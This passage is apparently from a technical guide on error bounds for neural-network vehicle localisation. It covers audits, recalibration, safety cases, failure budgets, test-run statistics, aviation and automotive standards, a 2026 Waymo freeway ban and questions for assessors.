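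For the example vehicle, the observable quantity could be a light meter's reading. That would help at dusk, but the meter wouldn't respond to a parked van. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know r without prior knowledge of the change. They estimate r from data gathered in the new environment or, if there are none, in similar ones.

### When to recalibrate, retrain or withdraw the claim

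Because monitors do not detect every lapse, the developer needs regular audits, in which a surveying instrument records the true position. Suppose the claimed whole-run miss rate is 5%, and the developer audits 20 runs and suspends the claim if there are four or more misses. If the true rate is 5%, the developer wrongly suspends the claim only 1.6% of the time. But if the rate has risen to 15%, the audit detects the change only about one time in three. An audit of 100 runs, with suspension at 11 or more misses, detects it about nine times in ten.

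After an alarm or a failed audit, the developer can proceed as follows:

1. Switch to the fallback, save the images, and measure the true position independently.
2. Check whether the vehicle was inside the claimed region and conditions. If it wasn't, the bound may still be valid, but the route or the region check needs repair.
3. If it was inside, compare the error with the bound, allowing for the accuracy of the instrument. A single larger error refutes a uniform bound, so withdraw it at once. For a whole-run bound, count the run as a miss and apply the audit limit.
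4. Look for the cause. Remount or repair a drifted camera, then repeat the audit. After a change of controller, collect new runs for a whole-run bound. For a uniform bound, check again that the vehicle stays in the region.
5. If the scene has changed temporarily, exclude that condition from the claim until it ends. If the change is permanent, recalibrate with new runs. For a uniform bound, resample every position from which the change is visible.
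6. If the new bound is within the controller's tolerance, keep the network. Otherwise, retrain it and calibrate the result on separate data, because no earlier bound applies to a retrained network.
7. Withdraw the claim if no cause emerges, or if conditions change faster than the developer can recalibrate. Recalibrating on whole runs can take more than a day of driving, whereas *VISION-SLS* can fit a rough envelope to 50 points.

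Repeated recalibration also lowers the confidence that all the bounds hold. If each of twelve monthly bounds has a 5% chance of resting on misleading data, and the data sets are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one does within the year. For 95% confidence over the whole year, each month's δ has to be about 0.4%.

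## Using the bound in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use under stated conditions. An error bound supports one step of that argument. To show that the example vehicle never leaves its square, a developer could argue as follows:

1. The controller keeps the vehicle inside as long as the position error never exceeds 0.5 m.
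2. The error never exceeds 0.5 m while the vehicle is in its operating region.
3. If the conditions for step 2 lapse, a monitor notices in time and the vehicle stops safely.

The bound is evidence for step 2 only. The brakes, the steering and the detection of pedestrians need arguments of their own.

Step 2 must also be true of the software that drives the vehicle. Developers often convert a trained network to run on smaller hardware, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, expects applicants to verify that such conversions preserve the model's properties. If the conversion can shift an estimate by 2 cm, a bound of 0.50 m becomes 0.52 m, and step 1 no longer applies. Calibrating the converted network instead of the original avoids this.

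### A failure budget

In a failure budget, the developer divides the acceptable risk among its sources. Suppose the operator of the example vehicle accepts a failure in at most one in 1,000 one-minute runs and wants 95% confidence that the rate is no higher. As before, a failure occurs when the vehicle relies on an estimate whose error exceeds the bound or when its fallback fails. The numbers below are invented.

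| Source of failure in a run | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Error above the bound under valid conditions (α) | 0.05% |
| Conditions lapse and the monitor misses it | 0.02% |
| Monitor notices the lapse, but the fallback fails | 0.01% |
| False alarm, and the fallback fails | 0.01% |
| Reserve | 0.01% |
| **Total** | **0.10%** |

| Reason the table above could be wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| Misleading calibration data (δ) | 1% |
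| Misleading data on the monitor and fallback | 2% |
| A false assumption | 2% |
| **Total** | **5%** |

Adding the two totals would be misleading, because the 0.1% is a share of runs and the 5% is the risk that the true share is higher, perhaps much higher.

The first line requires 9,209 independent runs, or 153 hours of driving, without an error above a bound fixed in advance. The monitor lines rest on four assumptions: conditions lapse in at most 0.2% of runs, the monitor misses at most 10% of lapses, false alarms occur in at most 0.2% of runs, and the fallback fails at most 5% of the time. If the developer accepts a 0.5% risk of misleading data for each assumption, supporting all four takes 2,647 runs with neither a lapse nor a false alarm, 51 staged lapses, all detected by the monitor, and 104 successful trials of the fallback. The 2,647 runs can be part of the 9,209.

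More data of this kind cannot reduce the 2% allowed for false assumptions. If the surveying instrument that supplies the true positions is off by 30 cm, or next winter looks unlike the last one, every further run with the same instrument in the same season will have the same flaw. A million runs would raise the overall confidence to just under 98%, and if an assessor put the doubt about assumptions at 6%, no number of runs would support a 95% claim. A second instrument, runs in another season or an independent check of the proof can help. The 2% is a judgement, so the safety case should name the person who made it.

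A uniform bound would remove the first line of the budget and allow a small δ with comparatively little extra data. In the sampling theorem's example, lowering δ from 5% to one in a billion raises the number of images from 1.19 million to about 1.9 million. For the same change, the cruder argument without averaging needs about 90,000 runs instead of 33,000. But nobody can be that sure of a Lipschitz constant, or that the scene has stayed the same. Once δ is well below the probability that an assumption is wrong, lowering it further adds almost nothing to the safety case.

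### What test runs can show

If a system fails in a fraction f of runs, the probability of seeing no failure in N independent runs is (1 − f)^N. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N.

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. For the example vehicle, that is 500 hours of driving. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,400 runs. If the developer changes the network after a failure, the old runs don't count towards the new version's total.

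A system that only just meets the target, with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 5% chance of passing this test by completing 30,000 runs without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, the developer needs a system with a true failure rate of about 1 in 284,000, which is about 28 times lower than the rate the test can demonstrate.

Aircraft must meet much stricter limits. Under the European guidance for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, the permitted rate of a failure condition depends on its severity. The last two columns apply the 3/N rule.

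| Severity | Maximum rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for one aircraft flying non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Aircraft manufacturers meet the last two limits by combining hardware failure rates with redundancy and a controlled software development process, rather than by test flying. EASA notes that the reliability of conventional software "is not quantified per se", so a miss rate α has no obvious place in the traditional calculation. For learned components, however, EASA wants performance measures from which the applicant can estimate the probability of each relevant failure mode.

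For road vehicles, the functional-safety standard ISO 26262 has a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours at its strictest level. Showing that by testing would take 300 million failure-free hours. The target does not cover perception errors, which occur even when the hardware works. A target could also be based on road deaths. The United States had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, so a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher.

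Validating the size of rare errors takes more samples than validating how often they occur. Dean and colleagues considered estimating a bound after the fact instead of relying on theoretical constants that nobody can measure. Because the bootstrap fails for maxima, they also considered conditional value at risk, the average error in a chosen worst share of cases. They noted that guaranteeing "five 9s" of reliability (99.999%) this way takes billions of samples. By the 3/N rule, 300,000 independent cases without a miss are enough to show that errors stay below a fixed limit 99.999% of the time. But only one case in 100,000 falls in the worst 0.001%, so averaging the error over 10,000 such cases takes a billion samples.

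### What regulators and standards ask for

EASA's 2024 guidance comes closest to asking for an error bound, but the bound applies only to average error. One of its objectives reads, "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Such a bound limits the gap between a model's average error on its training data and its expected error in operation. It doesn't limit the error at any particular state. The faulty map in the one-dimensional example has an average error of zero, so it would satisfy the bound.

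The word "uniform" can also mislead here. Classical generalisation bounds, such as those of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, are uniform because they hold for every model in a family at once, not for every state. EASA gives this example, where N is the number of training samples and D measures the complexity of the model family:

gap < √((D·ln(2N/D) + ln(1/δ))/N).

Here, the error is the share of images whose position estimate is off by more than 0.5 m. With D = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and 1.19 million independent images, the formula allows a gap of 52 percentage points. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data, and suggests bounds from a large separate test set, which don't depend on the model's complexity. With 2,000 independent test cases, the standard formula (Hoeffding's inequality) gives a bound of 2.7 percentage points. Another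 objective requires applicants to check their generalisation bounds on test data.

Applicants must also define an operational domain for the whole system and refine it for the learned component. The definition should include dependencies between parameters, such as a range of speeds that depends on the weather. To check whether the data cover this domain, EASA suggests dividing it into cells and counting the samples in each. A dense-sampling proof needs the same count, but EASA doesn't derive an error bound from it. EASA also expects tests at edge and corner cases, and describes formal verification as promising but so far limited to local evaluations.

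For now, EASA accepts learned components only below its two highest assurance levels, A and B, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Its newer texts are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2025) announced that a second proposal, in 2026, would apply them to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) opened a third issue of its guidance for comment, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. In a summary for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said it expects evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. The summary mentions generalisation and robustness but no worst-case bound.

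The joint standard by the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is also unfinished. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, six months later than planned. According to the committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models trained on labelled data and frozen before use, up to assurance level C. System-level requirements determine the performance and data quality a developer must show. The presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of errors. It doesn't mention a worst-case bound, though a developer could presumably offer one as evidence that a threshold is met.

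Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects to the draft's focus on the development process instead of the finished model. The FAA wants requirements and evidence on six characteristics of the model: precision, behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, confidence in the output, sensitivity to input changes, and completeness of the data. A uniform bound would be evidence about the finished model, so it fits the FAA's approach better than it fits a process standard. However, the expected error on the list is a statistical measure, while a uniform bound limits the maximum error.

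Two documents for road vehicles leave the choice of evidence more open. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends existing vehicle-safety standards to AI. Its published scope includes hazards from inadequate outputs as well as from hardware faults, but sets no limit on perception error. Developers following it should derive safety requirements for the AI system and its data and support them with an assurance argument. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case. Developers have to define the operational design domain, argue that training and testing cover it, and track safety indicators after release. The standard sets no pass/fail criteria for performance, so developers may use a worst-case bound but don't have to.

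### A product that came close

Neither EASA's 2026 conference summary nor Bezzecchi and colleagues identify a certified product that relied on a uniform error bound. Such a product could still exist, because applicants rarely publish their compliance documents.

The nearest case that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe is a small neural network that Collins Aerospace developed to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, which does not involve a camera. It replaces an algorithm that takes more computing power. Collins chose a function at level D, the lowest level with assurance requirements, so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. The company described the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process, and submitted test results. The FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, which is a method of showing that the function meets the rules. It did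 not relax the requirements on the grounds that the network was only one component of a larger system.

A worst-case bound would be easier to establish here than for a localiser. The original algorithm gives the correct answer for any input, so engineers could compare the learned version with it on as fine a grid as they liked, without driving or taking measurements. They would still need to bound the error between grid points. Bezzecchi and colleagues don't report that Collins did this.

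### When a regulator narrows the operating domain

A permitted operating domain can shrink after deployment. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both commercial service and driverless testing. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that cars had repeatedly entered work zones and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. California's restriction will remain until the company corrects the problems,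 according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

This case is relevant because the department excluded all freeways, not just construction closures. A car can avoid freeways through its choice of route, but to avoid closures it has to recognise each one, and these cars had just driven into one. An exclusion in a safety case should likewise be one that the operator can enforce without relying on the component in question. Nothing suggests that a uniform error bound played any part in this case, and a car can also enter a closure for reasons other than perception, such as an outdated map or a poor planning decision.

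Narrowing the region also reduces the error that the safety case can tolerate. Suppose a new building makes images unreliable near the edge of the example square, and the operator reduces the claimed radius from 10 m to 9 m. With a route that reaches 8 m from the centre and a closed-loop sensitivity of 4, the tolerable error falls from 0.5 m to 0.25 m. The old bound of 0.5 m may still hold throughout the smaller square, but it no longer guarantees that the vehicle stays inside, so the operator also has to limit the route to 7 m from the centre.

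### Questions for an assessor

1. **What is random, and how long does each probability last?** The answer should distinguish a risk taken once, when the data were drawn, from a risk taken on every image or run.
2. **What should the system not be used for?** EASA recommends this question to aviation authorities. A useful follow-up is how the vehicle would know that it had left the permitted conditions if its camera were wrong.
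3. **Can this controller tolerate the bound on this route?** Ask for the calculation with the current software, speed limits and map.
4. **Which constants came from samples?** Double each Lipschitz constant or slope bound and see whether the safety argument survives.
5. **Which version did the developer test?** The network, its conversion, the camera and the image processing should all match those in the vehicle.
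6. **How many independent runs were there, and what happened to the failures?** Ask for every run, including those that the developer stopped early or excluded, and for the changes made after each failure.
7. **How would the developer find out that the bound was false?** There should be a measurement independent of the camera, a schedule for taking it, and a result that would lead the developer to withdraw the claim.
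8. **Who judged the assumptions, and what would change their mind?** An allowance of 2% with no name or reason behind it is just a number that makes the budget add up.
9. **Can someone else repeat the calculation?** The assessor needs the individual errors, the true positions and the code, not just a coverage rate.
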